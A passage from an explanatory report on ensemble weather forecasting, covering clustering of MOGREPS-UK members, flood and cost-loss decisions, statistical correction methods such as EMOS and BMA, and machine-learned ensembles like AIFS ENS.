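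For four clusters, the tool then tries all 3,060 possible choices of four central members, or medoids, from the 18. For each choice, it assigns every remaining member to the nearest medoid, and it keeps the choice with the smallest total distance. A medoid is an unaltered model forecast, so it has none of the false light rain of an average map.

The team applied this method to the global ensemble and to MOGREPS-UK from June to August 2023. Clustering the fine-grid forecasts over the whole UK domain gave no clear advantage over clustering the global ones. The clusters from the two ensembles became more alike at longer lead times, as expected if the large-scale weather entering through the boundaries determines the groups, but they never became identical. At the longest lead times, about a third of the medoids in the global ensemble were also medoids in MOGREPS-UK, compared with the 22% expected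 by chance.

In both ensembles, cluster size was a fairly reliable guide to which medoid would be closest to the radar. If 12 of the 18 members belong to a cluster, its medoid should be the closest about two-thirds of the time, and the observed frequencies broadly followed this rule, especially later in the forecast. However, the closest of the four medoids could still be inaccurate. When the team treated the radar as a nineteenth member, the radar often formed a cluster of its own because the ensembles had too little spread.

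When the clustering method has to divide the members into more groups than the weather supports, it tends to separate a single member from an otherwise natural group. With three clusters, almost 60% of the earliest MOGREPS-UK forecasts had a cluster with only one member, compared with 38% of the global forecasts. A single-member cluster may therefore be a real alternative or just a product of the method.

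The result for the whole UK is limited because it covers one unusually stormy summer and the tool compared the position of the rain but not its intensity. On average, the wettest 10% of points included amounts as low as 0.7 mm in three hours. Gainford and colleagues generally recommend a higher threshold for hazardous weather.

Fine-grid clustering did help in the one regional case studied. On 12 June 2023, thunderstorms caused flooding in Wales and central England. The team clustered both ensembles over the area that forecasters had identified that day as most at risk. The global ensemble forecast the storms poorly, and its clusters did not give useful guidance on their location. MOGREPS-UK produced a central scenario with 13 members, a southerly one with four and a northerly one with a single member. The medoid of the largest cluster matched the radar observations best over the full 12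 hours.

Gainford and colleagues therefore recommend global clustering for large areas and fine-grid clustering for regions at risk. The evidence for the second recommendation is weaker because it comes from one case, in which the team judged by eye that three clusters worked best.

### When one member is enough

A single member can legitimately be used as a forecast when someone needs a scenario in which the rain, clouds, wind and pressure are consistent with each other and a front passes one town before the next. An emergency planner can use it to work out which roads would flood first and where crews would be needed. A map of average or local maximum values cannot give a realistic sequence of events.

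The planner should not treat the scenario as a best guess, because a perturbed member has a larger error on average than the control, and a member chosen for its severity will usually be more extreme than the weather that follows. No member will match the weather exactly, so a probability of "one in 18" can only be the chance of similar weather, and that chance depends on how similar the weather has to be.

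A user who wants a single map could choose the ensemble's medoid, the member closest to all the others. In the 2023 study, this member was usually slightly closer to the radar observations than the medoid of the largest cluster, and closer than the members were on average. The two medoids were the same member 70 to 80% of the time early in the forecast, but less than 50% of the time at the longest lead times.

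### Passing members to a flood model

A river responds to the rain over its whole catchment and to the order in which that rain falls. Suppose towns A and B from the table drain into the same river, which floods if their combined rainfall exceeds 10 mm. The average map shows a total of 4 mm for the two towns, so a flood model that used it would predict no flood. If the model runs once for each member, the river floods in members 1 and 2, which gives a 33% chance of flooding.

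The separate probabilities for the towns would not give the chance of a flood either. If both storms occurred in the same member, each town would still have a 17% chance of heavy rain, but the river would flood in one member out of six instead of two. Only the complete members show which places are wet together, so a centre should run the flood model on each member first and then count the floods.

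Running a flood model on each member's rain assumes that the timing, amount and position of the rain are realistic enough for the river. Errors in position may matter little for a large catchment, but a small one can easily lie between the storms in all 18 members. Hydrologists could move each member's rain by some tens of kilometres in several directions and run the flood model again. Nine positions per member would take 162 runs, and moving the rain would be misleading where hills determine its location.

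### Choosing the member that matches the latest observations

By early afternoon, forecasters can compare the morning's members with radar, and they may be tempted to keep only the member that has the showers in the right place. Doing so assumes that a member that matches the radar now will stay accurate.

A simple calculation shows how strong that assumption is. Suppose that the truth and the members have a spread of 1 about the same centre, both now and later, and that a member's present distance from the centre has a correlation ρ with its later distance. A member that matches the truth exactly now will later have an average squared error of

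2 × (1 − ρ²)

because the later, unpredictable parts of the member and of the truth are independent. In a large ensemble, the forecaster could instead average all the members that match now, and the squared error would be half as large:

| Correlation between now and later | One matching member | Average of all matching members | Average of the full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
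| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The matching member is better than a random one (which has a squared error of 2) as long as any correlation remains, but it becomes worse than the average of the full ensemble once the correlation falls below 0.71. This happens after one hour if the correlation halves every two hours, as it might for showers, and after 12 hours if it halves every 24 hours, as it might for the position of a front. Errors in the observations would shorten both times.

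A small ensemble may also contain no member that matches in every respect. If each of three independent features is about right in a third of the members, all three will be right in only one member in 27. The forecaster then has to decide which feature matters most, and may choose a member that has the right showers today but the wrong front tomorrow.

There is little direct evidence on how long the advantage lasts in a convection-permitting ensemble. Mylne lists sub-setting, which keeps some members and discards others, among the methods the Met Office researched between 2022 and 2024, but gives no results. In one example, the storms of 12 June 2023, the southerly scenario was the closest to the radar from noon to 3 pm UTC. The storms then moved north-west while that scenario stayed too far south, and for the next six hours, when the storms were heaviest, the largest cluster had the best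 medoid. A forecaster who had chosen by the first three hours would have picked the wrong scenario. However, one member of the largest cluster was more accurate than that cluster's medoid in all four three-hour periods, so a lasting advantage is possible, though it is less clear that anyone could have identified that member in time.

Each hour, MOGREPS-UK starts new members from an analysis that includes new observations, which is a more systematic way to use them than picking out members that match the radar. An older member that matches the radar is therefore worth favouring only if it is better than the newest members, not just better than others of its own age. Giving more weight to several matching members would be safer than relying on one.

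### The end of separate deterministic forecasts

For decades, centres ran a single (deterministic) forecast on their finest grid and used a coarser ensemble to judge how far to trust it. Mylne, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Use Cases for Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, report that some centres are now moving to forecasts based entirely on ensembles because ensembles have greater skill.

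ECMWF first gave the ensemble the same grid as its high-resolution forecast (HRES). It then made HRES and the ensemble's control scientifically identical, so for a time it produced the same forecast twice. ECMWF (2026) announced on 12 May that it had removed the duplication. As it had explained beforehand, this meant stopping the old control and renaming the HRES data "ENS control". Users still receive an unperturbed forecast on the finest grid. ECMWF also issues a single forecast from its machine-learned model, alongside a machine-learned ensemble.

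The Met Office planned a larger change, which was to make MOGREPS-UK its main model for UK forecasts with the 1.5 km grid that Mylne expected from 2026. The January 2026 upgrade did not include this step, and the Met Office's list of operational systems after the upgrade still includes the UKV as a separate deterministic forecast. Twice a day, the UKV runs for five days, as far ahead as the ensemble. *A year in the cloud*, a 2026 Met Office article about its new supercomputer, lists new ensemble configurations among future improvements. The Met Office does not appear to have announced the switch by early December 2026.

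Running the ensemble on the UKV's grid would take about three times as much computing per member, because the UKV has 1.75 times as many grid columns and takes time steps of 60 seconds instead of 100. Ending the UKV forecasts would free only about 13% of the extra computing needed to run the present ensemble schedule on that grid. The Met Office would still need short UKV forecasts, or a replacement for them, to produce the analysis from which the members start.

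The ensemble is already the main UK model in some respects. Mylne reports that IMPROVER, the system behind the Met Office's website and app, uses MOGREPS-UK as its only input from 12 hours to four and a half days ahead. When the Met Office evaluated the January upgrade, scores for the UKV and the ensemble led to different conclusions about visibility forecasts. The evaluators trusted the ensemble's scores more because they were more consistent and better suited to judging probabilities.

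### Whether to keep a prominent control

Centres that retire their deterministic forecasts still have to decide how prominently to display the control. It is worth continuing to run because its average error is smaller than that of any one perturbed member, at least for large-scale weather. Developers can use it to see the effect of a model change without random perturbations, and some customers' software accepts only one forecast. ECMWF's control also runs before the rest of the ensemble, so it can reach users sooner.

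The control is also the most natural single choice early in the forecast. In the first period that Gainford and colleagues examined, the control was a medoid far more often than any other member, as expected while the others still lie around it. Most of this difference had disappeared by the third or fourth day.

The argument against giving the control member prominence is that people can mistake a map labelled "control" for the real forecast and see the other members as minor variations. ECMWF tells users not to prefer the control and warns that fine detail can look "beguilingly realistic" even when it is unpredictable. In MOGREPS-UK, the control may also be among the oldest members, and for showers it can be as far from the ensemble mean as any other member.

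On balance, centres should keep the control for development and for users who cannot handle an ensemble, but should not display it as the main forecast. The central member would often be a better single map for the public, because it is selected afresh for each forecast. However, the 2023 study did not compare it directly with the control, so centres would need to test this first.

### Turning a probability into a decision

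Mylne, in *Predictability from a Forecast Provider's Perspective*, describes how forecasters learn about their customers' businesses so that they can advise on the risks that matter to each one. The cost-loss model puts this into numbers. Protection costs C, and an unprotected customer loses L if the event happens. With a probability p, the expected loss without protection is p × L, so protection is worth buying when

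p > C / L

Suppose a builder would lose £20,000 if heavy rain flooded an open excavation, and hiring pumps to prevent this costs £2,000 for the day. Hiring them is worthwhile on average when the probability of heavy rain is above 10%, which is the cost divided by the loss. With 18 equally likely members, the builder should hire the pumps when at least two members have heavy rain, because one in 18 is 5.6% and two in 18 is 11.1%. If the pumps cost £8,000, the threshold would be 40%, or at least eight members.

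To see what the probabilities are worth, take 100 days with reliable forecasts: 60 days with no chance of heavy rain, 20 with a 5% chance, 10 with a 20% chance and 10 with a 50% chance. On average, heavy rain falls on eight of them. The total cost of pumps and flood damage is then:

| When the builder hires pumps | Pumps cost £2,000 | Pumps cost £8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | £160,000 | £160,000 |
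| Every day | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| When one randomly chosen member has heavy rain | £117,000 | £165,000 |
| When the probability is above 10% | £60,000 | £180,000 |
| When the probability is above 40% | £80,000 | £140,000 |
| Only on the days when heavy rain falls (perfect forecast) | £16,000 | £64,000 |

The best rule for hiring pumps depends on their price, even though the weather and the forecasts are the same. A forecaster who issued only "heavy rain" or "no heavy rain" would have to choose one threshold for everybody, which would be wrong for some of them. When pumps are expensive, following a single member is even worse than never hiring pumps. This comparison assumes the member is chosen at random. A control near the centre of the ensemble would forecast heavy rain on different days, but both builders would still receive the same yes-or-no forecast.

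Underspread ensembles tend to give unlikely events too low a probability, so in this model they do most harm to users with cheap protection and large potential losses, as is often the case in flood defence. If the true chance is 15% on days when the forecast is 5%, the builder with cheap pumps will leave the site unprotected and face an expected loss of £3,000 a day to save £2,000. The builder with expensive pumps would make the same decision at either probability.

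Real decisions are more complicated. Protection may only partly work, a large loss may bankrupt a firm that could afford many small ones, and a builder can often wait for the next forecast. Waiting is worth more when the forecast is likely to become much clearer and the pumps will still be available at short notice.

### Whether people can use probabilities

These benefits depend on people understanding what a probability means. In *Probability forecasts*, a two-part review in the Royal Meteorological Society's magazine *Weather*, Mylne (2026) argues that ensembles offer more skill and information than deterministic forecasts but are harder to interpret and communicate. According to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the review brings together 25 years of research. Mylne told Meteorological Technology International that the research suggests meteorologists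 were wrong to assume, as they often had, that probabilities would confuse people and undermine their confidence in the forecast.

*People don't understand probabilities*, a literature review for a scientific conference, finds consistent evidence that people understand probabilities and make better decisions with them, provided that the probabilities are presented appropriately.

Roulston's *Presenting Uncertainty in 5-day site-specific forecasts on the web* describes a Met Office questionnaire about ways to show uncertainty in temperature forecasts. It was on the Met Office's public website for a week in June 2006 and drew 1,144 responses from outside the organisation. People who visit a weather website and choose to answer are unlikely to be typical of the public, and preferring one chart does not prove that they understand it. The project also tested understanding directly, in experiments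 with undergraduates at the University of Exeter's experimental economics laboratory. Such experiments measure what people do with a forecast, though students may be more comfortable with numbers than most users.

A later online game reached a wider group. The Industrial Mathematics KTN, a British network that links mathematicians with industry, describes the game's design as randomised, so differences in score between the groups should come from the format of the forecasts rather than from differences between the players. In PreventionWeb's *Weather forecast*, the project leader, Liz Stephens of the University of Bristol, reported that players who saw probabilities scored higher on average than those who did not. Some formats were easier to understand than others, and average scores fell with age. These results were preliminary and came from volunteers who risked only points.

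The randomised game and the wider literature make a good case for publishing probabilities, but they are less useful for choosing between the products of a convection-permitting ensemble. A percentage chance of rain is much simpler than 18 postage-stamp maps or a set of clusters, and people who use the percentage well may still struggle with the maps or clusters. Mylne also led the development of MOGREPS, so independent tests with real decisions would strengthen the case, particularly tests with the emergency services and flood forecasters who see the more detailed products.

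## How statistical correction and learned models treat the members

Forecasting centres usually correct an ensemble before they turn it into percentages, because percentages counted directly from the members reflect the ensemble's bias and lack of spread. They also apply to grid boxes, while most users want a forecast for one point. Raftery (2009), in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging and EMOS*, notes that ensembles tend to have too little spread, especially near the ground.

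Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, examined gust forecasts for 175 German weather stations in 2016 from COSMO-DE, a 20-member ensemble on a 2.8 km grid. If the measured gust behaved statistically like another member, it would lie within the ensemble's range about 90% of the time (19 times in 21). It did so only 43% of the time six hours ahead and 60% of the time 18 hours ahead. A standard correction based on earlier years produced ranges meant to contain the same 90% of gusts, and they contained 93% and 92% at those lead times. Observation error probably caused some of the original shortfall, but a correction for station forecasts does not need to separate the causes.

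### One curve for the whole ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, replaces the members with a single smooth distribution. For temperature this is usually a bell curve. With one control and 17 perturbed members, its formulas are

mean = a + b₀x₀ + b₁(x₁ + … + x₁₇)

variance = c + dS²

where x₀ is the control's forecast, x₁ to x₁₇ are the perturbed members' forecasts, and S² is the variance of the perturbed members. The constant a removes a fixed bias. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and d sets how strongly the forecast responds to changes in spread from day to day. A computer chooses the five numbers that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. The perturbed members share the coefficient b₁ because they are exchangeable, while the control can have its own.

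Suppose the control forecasts a minimum of 1.0°C for a town tonight. Five perturbed members forecast 0.5°C, seven forecast 1.5°C and five forecast 2.5°C. No member forecasts a temperature below 0°C, so the raw count gives a 0% chance of frost. If past forecasts gave a = 0, b₀ = 0.15, b₁ = 0.05, c = 0.5 and d = 1.6, the corrected mean is 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 25.5 = 1.43°C. S² is 0.625, so the variance is 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.625 = 1.5°C² and the standard deviation is 1.22°C. The corrected chance of frost is then 12%.

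### A weighted curve for each member

Bayesian model averaging, or BMA, puts a curve around each member's bias-corrected forecast and adds the curves together. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, proposed it as a way to correct underspread ensembles. Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting (2010), in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, then adapted it to ensembles with exchangeable members, which must have equal weights and identically shaped curves. For one control and 17 perturbed members, the forecast distribution is

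p(y) = w₀g₀(y | x₀) + w₁[g₁(y | x₁) + … + g₁(y | x₁₇)]

with w₀ + 17w₁ = 1. Once the control's weight is known, so is everyone else's. If w₀ is 0.15, each perturbed member has a weight of 0.85/17 = 0.05. Using bell curves with a standard deviation of 1°C and the same forecasts as before, the chance of frost is:

| Members | Forecast | Weight of each | Chance of frost under each curve | Contribution to the total |
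|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.0°C | 0.15 | 15.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 perturbed | 0.5°C | 0.05 | 30.9% | 7.7% |
| 7 perturbed | 1.5°C | 0.05 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 perturbed | 2.5°C | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| All 18 | | | | 12.6% |

The result is close to the EMOS figure because the members form one compact group. If half of them forecast a cloudy night at 5°C and half a clear one at −3°C, BMA would give a distribution with two peaks, whereas EMOS would put its single peak near 1°C, which no member forecasts. For rain, BMA uses curves that combine a chance of no rain with a skewed distribution of amounts.

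The computer starts with a guess at the weights and repeats two steps until they settle. First, it works out, for each past night, what share of the probability at the observed temperature came from each member. If the thermometer had read 0.0°C in the example, the control's curve would have supplied 21% of the total, more than its weight of 15%. The computer then sets the control's new weight to its average share over all the past nights. It gives the perturbed members equal new weights by averaging their shares over both nights and members.

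A member's weight can differ from its probability of being the best forecast, although Fraley and colleagues describe it as that probability. In an ideal ensemble where the control is always at the centre of the truth's distribution and the spread never changes, the best fit would give the control all the weight, because one curve of the right width around it matches that distribution. Yet some perturbed member would be closer to the truth on most days. In a real ensemble, the perturbed members receive weight when the control is off-centre or when the spread changes with the weather.

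For the seven groups of MOGREPS-UK members described earlier, the constraint becomes

w₀ + 2u₁ + 3(u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅ + u₆) = 1

where u₁ is the weight of the two perturbed members as old as the control, and the other u's belong to the five sets of three. That leaves six weights to estimate instead of 17. They would also have to vary with the hour, because the control's age does.

### Whether sharing a weight improves the forecast

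Fraley and colleagues tested group weights on two ensembles run by the University of Washington on grids of 36 and 45 km. The smaller one had eight members with eight different driving models, and the larger one had 80 exchangeable members. The team corrected 24-hour temperature forecasts at up to 590 sites in 2007, using the previous 30 days of data to fit each forecast. The average CRPS in °C was:

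| | 8 distinct members | 80 exchangeable members | All 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.96 | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| After BMA | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.48 |

Before correction, adding the 80 weaker members to the eight-member ensemble made it worse because each had the same weight as a better member, but adding them with suitable weights improved it.

Sharing one weight among the 80 exchangeable members did not improve the CRPS, which was 1.48°C whether they shared a weight or each had its own. The separate weights fluctuated from day to day, but their sum hardly changed. Sharing reduced the number of distinct weights to estimate from 88 to nine and required much less computing. Fluctuating weights might do more harm with less training data or fewer members.

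Forecasters can still use BMA when a run fails, by dropping the missing member's curve and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In 2006, 16% of the eight-member ensemble's 48-hour temperature forecasts were missing at least one member.

### Neural networks that ignore the order of the members

EMOS and BMA use only a few properties of the ensemble, and a neural network could in principle learn which others matter. But an ordinary network given 18 numbers in a fixed order could treat member 7 differently from member 8 because of chance patterns in the training data. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output however the members are ordered. One common design is

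output = D(average of E(xᵢ) over all members)

The network learns a function E during training and applies the same E to every member. It then averages the results and passes the average to a second function D, which produces the forecast distribution. If E returned x and x² for a member with forecast value x, the averages would determine the ensemble's mean and variance, similar to the statistics EMOS uses. If E returned 1 for gusts above 20 m/s and 0 otherwise, the average would be the fraction of members above that speed.

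A network that ignores the members' order can still treat the control and older members differently. A developer could include each member's age, and a marker for the control, among the values that go into E. Shuffling the members would then leave the output unchanged, but the network could learn to rely less on older members.

Höhlein and colleagues compared two permutation-invariant designs with networks that received only summary statistics. For the German gusts, the average CRPS in m/s was:

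| | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| EMOS | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Networks using summary statistics | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Networks using every member | 0.79–0.80 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.95–0.96 |

Both kinds of network clearly improved on EMOS, but those given every member did no better than those given summaries. The networks also used dozens of other variables that EMOS lacked, such as temperature and radiation, so their improvement does not come only from how they treat the members. In a second test, the team trained networks on 11-member ECMWF temperature forecasts and applied them to 51-member ones. The best network using every member scored 0.62°C for the next day, compared with 0.64°C for those using summaries, and the advantage disappeared for forecasts three days ahead.

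To find out what information the networks used, Höhlein and colleagues swapped the ensemble values of one variable between forecasts with nearly the same ensemble mean. This kept the mean nearly unchanged but scrambled the ensemble's other properties. For many supporting variables, the forecasts kept almost all of their skill, so the mean contained nearly all the useful information. For the gust forecasts themselves, no single property was enough. They suggest that the data may have been too limited to reveal finer patterns, or that the ensembles do not represent those patterns meaningfully. A longer archive would solve only the first problem.

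COSMO-DE was an imperfect test because it combined four sets of members with slightly different model configurations, though the team judged the sets similar enough to treat as exchangeable. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) provides station forecasts from COSMO and its successor, ICON, and an example of statistical correction, so researchers can repeat such comparisons with newer convection-permitting forecasts.

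### How IMPROVER combines MOGREPS-UK with other models

IMPROVER, the Met Office's correction and blending system, produces forecasts from the present to 14 days ahead. *Recent updates to the Met Office IMPROVER post-processing system* (Moseley, Ayliffe and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as MOGREPS-UK, the UKV, the Met Office's global ensemble and ECMWF forecasts. Rain forecasts also start with a nowcast, which extrapolates the movement of existing rain. MOGREPS-UK is the only input for part of the forecast range, and the other sources matter mainly before and after that period.

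IMPROVER converts each source to probabilities at the start, then applies physical and statistical corrections until the sources' distributions are similar enough to blend. Without these corrections, a forecast could jump as one model replaced another, even if the expected weather had not changed. A simple blend is a weighted average, so if the nowcast gives a 60% chance of rain with a weight of 0.3 and MOGREPS-UK gives 40% with a weight of 0.7, the blended chance is 46%. IMPROVER does most of its processing on a 2 km grid centred on the UK or a 10 km global grid and extracts forecasts for individual sites at the end, which helps keep maps and site forecasts consistent.

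In the year to mid-2025, the Met Office replaced EMOS for temperature, wind speed and gusts with a related method called SAMOS. SAMOS works with anomalies, which are departures from what is normal for each place. A valley and a mountain top have very different temperatures, but an anomaly of +2°C means much the same in both, so they can share correction coefficients more easily.

### Putting the members back together

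Converting members to probabilities loses information about how the weather in different places is related, which a flood model needs. EMOS and BMA also lose this information when they correct each town separately, because a value drawn from one town's distribution doesn't correspond to any particular value in another's.

Ensemble copula coupling restores the connection by using the original members as a template. The forecaster takes as many evenly spaced values from each corrected distribution as there are members, and assigns them in the members' original order. Suppose that the corrected rainfall values are 1, 5 and 12 mm for town A and 0, 3 and 9 mm for town B:

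| | Original, A | Original, B | Corrected, A | Corrected, B | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 mm | 6 mm | 1 mm | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| Member 2 | 4 mm | 2 mm | 5 mm | 3 mm | 8 mm |
| Member 3 | 8 mm | 0 mm | 12 mm | 0 mm | 12 mm |

If a river below both towns floods when their combined rainfall exceeds 15 mm, none of the corrected members produces a flood. Pairing the two towns' highest values would give one member a total of 21 mm, and so a false one-in-three chance of a flood. The method keeps the errors in its template, so members that always put the storm in the wrong valley will still do so after correction. When several members are dry at a town, their order there is arbitrary.

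Another approach corrects the members directly:

corrected xᵢ = a + bx̄ + k(xᵢ − x̄)

Here x̄ is the ensemble mean, and a k above 1 widens the spread. The members keep their order, which preserves much of the original pattern. But each corrected member depends on all the others through x̄ unless b equals k. Roberts warned that this kind of dependence can bias the fair CRPS.

Moseley and colleagues list physically consistent rainfall scenarios for hydrological models as work in progress. Until IMPROVER can supply these scenarios, a flood forecaster who needs complete ones has to either use the original members, with their biases, or correct the members separately.

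### Training an ensemble on the CRPS

Developers use the CRPS to train the networks that generate machine-learned ensemble members, as well as to judge the members. ECMWF trains its global system, AIFS ENS, on past analyses. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that during training the network makes two forecasts from the same situation with different random noise. The network is then adjusted to reduce a CRPS-based loss, which is calculated by comparing both forecasts with the analysis for the forecast time.

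For two members, the fair CRPS is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The loss is zero when the true value y lies between the two members, and otherwise equals the distance from y to the nearer member. With members at 8 and 11°C, a true temperature of 10°C gives a loss of 0 and one of 13°C gives a loss of 2°C.

Training calculates each member separately from its own noise, which prevents the network from lowering the loss simply by making the members extremely different. If the network controlled both members together, it could put one far too low and the other far too high, and could even keep them exchangeable by choosing at random which was which. Two widely scattered, independent members, however, often fall on the same side of the truth, and the loss is then large. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes another learned global ensemble, notes that the average CRPS is lowest only when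 the members come from the same distribution as the truth. The two training members must therefore be independent draws for a given situation as well as exchangeable. Once trained, the network can produce any number of further members from new random seeds.

### What a control means in a learned ensemble

AIFS ENS has 50 perturbed members and a control. The control starts from the unperturbed analysis, but the model still adds random noise during the forecast, so the control is also a random draw, unlike the control of ECMWF's physical ensemble.

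This should reduce the control's advantage. Suppose a perturbed member has a variance of 1, half from its starting state and half from the noise, and the truth has the same variance. A perturbed member then has an average squared error of 2, and a control with noise has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The perturbed member's typical error is therefore only 15% larger than the control's, compared with the 41% found earlier for a control without noise. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that the control verifies better than the other members, with a possible gain of 6 to 12 hours. In ECMWF's older physical ensemble, the gain was just under a day at day 10.

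Some ensemble products also include a forecast from a separate model. According to ECMWF, the tropical cyclone tracks from AIFS ENS combine the 50 perturbed members, the control and a forecast from AIFS Single, which is deterministic. A user who gives all 52 tracks equal weight treats the AIFS Single forecast as exchangeable with the others, even though it comes from a different model and has smoother fields than the ensemble members.

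### The test of a 7,424-member ensemble

The members of the 7,424-member ensemble described earlier differ partly because they come from 29 versions of a network, each run 256 times. In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested whether members from different versions were interchangeable. For five variables, including temperature, moisture and wind, they averaged each ten-day forecast from the summer of 2023 over all the world's land and compared the spread between the versions' means with the spread within a version.

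The test is easy to pass because its threshold is loose and it uses global averages. If one version were 1°C too warm over Europe and 1°C too cool over an equal area of Asia, its land average would be unchanged, but a forecaster in either region could recognise that version. A stricter test would compare the versions region by region.

Members of the same version are not independent either. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) explains that the developers add each starting perturbation to the analysis and also subtract it, so the 256 members form 128 opposite pairs. The statistical model behind the test omits this pairing. Error growth has probably weakened the connection between partners by day ten, but the test would not show this.

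In the same experiment, the full ensemble improved the CRPS by less than about 5% over a 58-member ensemble. A reliable ensemble of exchangeable members would gain 1.7% from the increase in size alone. The benefit was larger for rare events. In one forecast of extreme heat in Louisiana, 58 members gave a probability of 17%, with a sampling uncertainty of 9 to 28%, while 7,424 gave 18%, with a range of 17 to 19%. Adding members reduces only the sampling uncertainty, so the probability will still be wrong if all the model versions have the same bias.

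### Better scores, extremes and realistic scenarios

ECMWF upgraded AIFS ENS to version 2 on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the model has a grid spacing of about 31 km and runs 51 members four times a day, out to 15 days. The new version is trained with a loss that compares forecasts with analyses at several spatial scales. It also prevents impossible values such as negative rainfall, which reduces the tiny false rain amounts that the first version produced.

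The upgrade was necessary partly because the learned system, AIFS, takes its starting states from the physical one. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 1's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when it started from analyses made with ECMWF's new physical model. Training on some of the new analyses removed the loss of skill, apart from a small effect on Arctic temperatures.

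In a year of forecasts to March 2025, the first version of AIFS ENS outperformed the physical ensemble by up to 25% on some upper-air measures. It also forecast near-surface temperature better at all lead times, but the physical ensemble forecast 10-metre wind better. The learned ensemble had too much spread in several upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson think this is because it used starting perturbations designed for the physical ensemble, which has larger errors.

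In the 2025 review of 30 years of ensembles, Mylne welcomes training on the CRPS but asks whether learned ensembles can supply meteorologically consistent scenarios and drive flood models. Average scores may not cover these uses, and Mylne also calls for tests on extremes. For example, a CRPS calculated separately at each grid point, like an ordinary rank histogram, cannot show whether the members combine the rainfall of two towns realistically. Clare and colleagues report that the new version of AIFS Single produced more realistic vertical motion in the tropics, but that this did not translate directly into better scores.

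Evidence on extremes is mixed. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles both gave early signs of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and the learned one was further off. Its grid was more than three times as coarse, so its larger shortfall may have little to do with machine learning. Two weeks later, the learned ensemble predicted the temperatures of a French heatwave better than the physical one.

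These results come from global models, so they do not show whether a learned ensemble could replace MOGREPS-UK. A 31 km grid cannot represent individual thunderstorms, and Mylne points out that to learn local weather, models will need finer training data than ERA5, the global record of past weather used to train AIFS. A fair comparison would run learned and physical ensembles on the same kilometre-scale grid and check the joint pattern of rain as well as the CRPS at each point.

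Mylne suggests using AIFS members to supply boundary conditions for some MOGREPS-UK members. The physical model would still generate the storms, while the learned ensemble would add variety to the large-scale weather. Members with different driving systems would no longer be exchangeable, so each group might need its own correction and weight in IMPROVER.
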